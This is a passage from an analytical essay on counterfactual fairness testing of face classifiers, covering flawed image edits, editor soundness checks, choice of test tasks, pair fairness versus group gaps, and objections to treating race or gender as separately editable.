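A large, consistent flip can still be misleading if the edit also changed the hair, makeup, lighting or identity. Human judges rejected more than two thirds of Jung and colleagues' edits. Newer editors also make unwanted changes. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested three of them on 1,680 portrait edits each and found that 8.0 to 13.4 percent of the edits changed the person's apparent race. If an edit meant to change gender also changes apparent race, the tester can't tell which change caused the flip.

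One way to test whether an unwanted change affects the results is to repeat the analysis without the pictures that contain it. Chen and colleagues had a model label every face as smiling, neutral or serious. In 12.1 percent of the pictures, the expression differed from the most common one among the versions of the same photograph. After they removed these pictures and recalculated who seemed safest to approach, the groups' win rates correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. They also checked for mismatches between an edited face and an unedited body. The gender gap in salary answers was 0.112 when the two matched and 0.148 when they did not, so the mismatch may have widened the gap but did not create it. These results are reassuring about expression and body shape, but other changes that were not checked could still affect the answers.

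Another reply is to test the editor itself. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes three measurements:

- Composition: request no change, and measure how much the picture changes anyway.
- Reversibility: change the attribute and change it back, then measure the distance from the original.
- Effectiveness: use a classifier or another program to check whether the attribute took the intended value.

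*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests also checking that changing attributes one after another, such as race and then gender, gives the same face as changing them together.

Good scores on these checks are necessary but not sufficient. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that always returns the original picture would score perfectly on composition and reversibility. Adversarial noise could score well on all three checks without changing anyone's apparent gender if it misleads the classifier used to measure effectiveness.

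In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues accepted that edits would be imperfect and measured the side effects. They generated sets of eight synthetic faces that varied in skin tone, hair length and gender. Five people rated each face on each of several attributes, including age, makeup, facial hair and smiling. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each attribute affected a gender classifier's errors, holding the other ratings constant. They collected about 520,000 ratings in total at 1.2 cents each, for a little over $6,000.

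The ratings changed the conclusion. On ordinary photographs of members of parliament, the classifiers made the most errors on darker-skinned women. On the matched faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but women with shorter hair were harder to classify, and age and facial hair also mattered. Hair length and skin tone were correlated in the parliamentary photographs, so part of the apparent effect of skin tone may have come from hair, although the darker-skinned women still received more wrong answers. A regression can adjust only for what the raters recorded, and Balakrishnan and colleagues later noticed that earrings, which they had not asked about, might matter.

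### When the correct answer changes

In some tasks, a changed prediction is ambiguous even when the edit is flawless. For example, DeepFAIT's VGGFace network identifies the celebrity in a photograph. Suppose an editor redraws a white actor as a Black man, and the network no longer outputs the actor's name. The network may be treating Black faces worse, or the change may be correct because the face is no longer the actor's. The network has no output for a face that isn't on its list, so it has to pick one of the celebrities, perhaps almost arbitrarily.

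If a face recognition network gives a different name after the race or gender of the person in a photograph is edited, a definition that requires equal labels counts the change as discrimination. But race and gender affect many of the features by which people recognise a face, so it is doubtful that the edit should make no difference to the answer. It would be more informative to compare how often the network recognises unedited photographs of people from different groups, or how much the same change in lighting reduces its accuracy for each group, because the correct name is known in both cases.

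Predicting age is a better task, because a person redrawn as another race should still look about as old. But the edit has to avoid changing features that also suggest age. Jung and colleagues' list of traits that mark sex includes hairline and skin texture, and a receding hairline can make a face look older. If the original person looked about 39, such a change could reasonably move the classifier's prediction from the thirties to the forties.

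Smile detection is a better test task still, because the correct answer stays the same if the mouth and eyes keep the same expression, and a human judge can check this easily. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) used it in an early test, *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. They changed one facial characteristic slightly at a time and found several that affected a smile classifier's predictions. An edit can still go wrong, for example by widening the smile while making the face female, but the error is visible.

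Whether a face is attractive is a matter of opinion. If the people who labelled the training photographs preferred pale skin, a classifier could predict their labels accurately by learning the same preference, so its accuracy would not show that it was unbiased. When Dash and colleagues retrained their classifier to give similar outputs for edited and reconstructed faces, the bias for black hair with pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell only from 82.6 to 82.3 percent.

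### Must a failure look natural?

Xiao and colleagues built LIMI because they thought earlier tools produced too many unrealistic cases. Their example is a loan to a ten-year-old. If a bank's classifier treats ten-year-old boys and girls differently, nobody is affected, because neither will apply. Counting such cases could make a classifier look much less fair than it is to real applicants. The equivalent for images is a face covered in speckle that no camera would produce.

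Testing with unnatural pairs can be defended on the grounds that even a rare failure exposes a defect. Under Zhang and colleagues' strict definition, one discriminatory pair is enough to prove a classifier unfair. An odd picture may also reveal a dependence that affects ordinary pictures less visibly. The usual check is to retrain the classifier on the odd pairs and see whether its predictions change less often across natural pairs. Xiao and colleagues report that retraining on LIMI's more natural cases improved two measures of individual fairness on tabular data by 45.67 and 32.81 percent. This shows that natural cases are useful for repair, but it doesn't rule out that unnatural ones are useful too.

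The argument from the definition has a technical gap for photographs. The definition compares a picture with its own edited version. If the picture is x + p, where p is the shared perturbation, and T is the edit, then the edited version is T(x + p), but the tests use T(x) + p. In a table the two are identical, because the race cell and the income cell can be changed in either order. The order can matter for photographs, because an image editor may change a perturbed photograph differently from an unperturbed one. If the predictions for a pair differ only after perturbation, this therefore doesn't strictly prove that the classifier violates the definition.

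I would give the objection that the images look unnatural more weight when a tester is claiming something about how people are treated. A speckled pair may be perfectly good for finding weak spots for a developer to examine.

### Fairer pairs and less equal groups

A classifier can pass a well-made pair test and still treat groups unequally. Training on pairs made Jung and colleagues' blond-hair classifier more consistent within pairs but widened the gap in its predictions between men and women with the same true hair colour.

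They attribute this to hair length, which, like sex traits, helps predict who is blond in CelebA. A network trained not to use sex traits can rely more on hair length instead. Editing hair length changed more of the answers after pair training than before, which supports this explanation.

An invented example shows how the gap arises. Suppose a classifier ignores sex traits completely and recognises a blond person with a probability of 0.9 if the hair is long and 0.5 if it is short. If 80 percent of blond women and 10 percent of blond men have long hair, it recognises

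women: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82 percent

men: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54 percent

No pair that differs only in sex traits would reveal this 28-point gap. Jung and colleagues prove that if a classifier gives both images in every such pair the same prediction, the gap cannot exceed the largest effect that hair length has on the prediction, averaged over the features that show the true label. In the example, that limit is 0.9 − 0.5, or 40 points. The proof assumes that sex traits do not cause hair length, although the two may be correlated. If the effect of hair length fell to 10 points, the gap would shrink to 7.

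Their remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation, therefore tries to limit both influences. It uses an ordinary classifier as a "teacher" for a new network. For each pair, the teacher's internal outputs for the two pictures are averaged to give one target:

target = ½ × (teacher's output for x + teacher's output for x′)

The new network is trained to match the average of the ordinary classifier's outputs for the two pictures. If those outputs are 2.0 and 1.0, the target for both pictures is 1.5. Averaging removes the difference between the pictures, and copying the ordinary classifier discourages the new network from relying more heavily on hair length. Jung and colleagues also keep the original penalty for disagreement within pairs.

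| Blond-hair classifier | Accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Group gap, in points | Answers changed by hair-length edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 | 15.27% |
| Training on pairs | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 | 20.37% |
| Distillation | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 | 10.85% |

For the smile classifier, distillation reduced the disparity from 18.06 to 7.94 percent and the group gap from 7.66 to 1.88 points. Accuracy fell from 90.85 to 89.26 percent.

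The large reduction in the group gap fits the explanation well, but the blond-hair classifier's error rate rose by more than half, from 4.47 to 6.92 percent. MFD, an earlier method that makes a network's internal features more alike across groups, performed similarly when Jung and colleagues added edited pictures to its training data. It had a disparity of 3.87 percent, a gap of 14.36 points, and a slightly higher accuracy than the remedy, at 93.78 percent. The results therefore support addressing pairs and groups together more strongly than they support this particular remedy.

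### Can race or gender change alone?

Jung and colleagues treat hair length as separate from sex, and some philosophers and legal scholars object to this kind of separation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, compare sex with religion. Being Catholic consists of certain beliefs, practices and doctrines, so it makes little sense to ask how someone would be treated if their Catholicism changed while these stayed fixed. They argue that sex, as a social category, is similar. The patterns in what men and women wear, study and aim for help make up the category and are not merely effects of it.

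Kohler-Hausmann has argued more generally that counterfactual causal models are the wrong way to detect discrimination in law and social science. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) build on such work in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* and conclude that counterfactual fairness tests may depend on an incoherent theory of what race is.

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring program that never reads an applicant's ethnicity. It hires anyone whose college rank is 5 or lower (lower is better), and anyone else whose score, years of experience minus college rank, is above −5. In the invented population, members of one ethnic group have 5 added to their rank. The program hires an applicant from outside that group with 12 years of experience and a rank of 15, because the score is −3. If the same applicant belonged to the group, their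 rank would be 20 and their score −8, and the program would reject them.

Akash and colleagues let college rank change with ethnicity and found 2,250 discriminatory pairs among 30,000 applicants. If they had held rank fixed, they would have found none, even though the program is the same. The result depends entirely on which attributes the tester lets change with ethnicity.

The best reply for image classifiers is that these tests need only perceived race or gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues define "gender" as what a casual observer would report on seeing the picture. Their synthetic faces depict no real person, so they have no gender beyond the perceived one. The classifier, too, receives only pixels. A tester can therefore meaningfully ask whether its output changes when a face looks female to observers, even if nobody could change a person's gender without changing anything else in that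 person's life.

I think this reply makes the experiment workable, but it doesn't settle which visible features to edit. Hair length, makeup and clothing all influence whether observers see a woman. If the tester keeps them fixed, a classifier that penalises long hair will pass, although most of the people it harms may be women. If the tester changes them, a changed prediction may be due to the hair alone. Dash and colleagues avoided the choice by not editing the "Male" attribute, because inconsistent social perceptions of gender made its causal relations hard to define. Balakrishnan and colleagues' regression requires the same choice, since it should adjust for features that are merely correlated with gender but not for those that gender influences.
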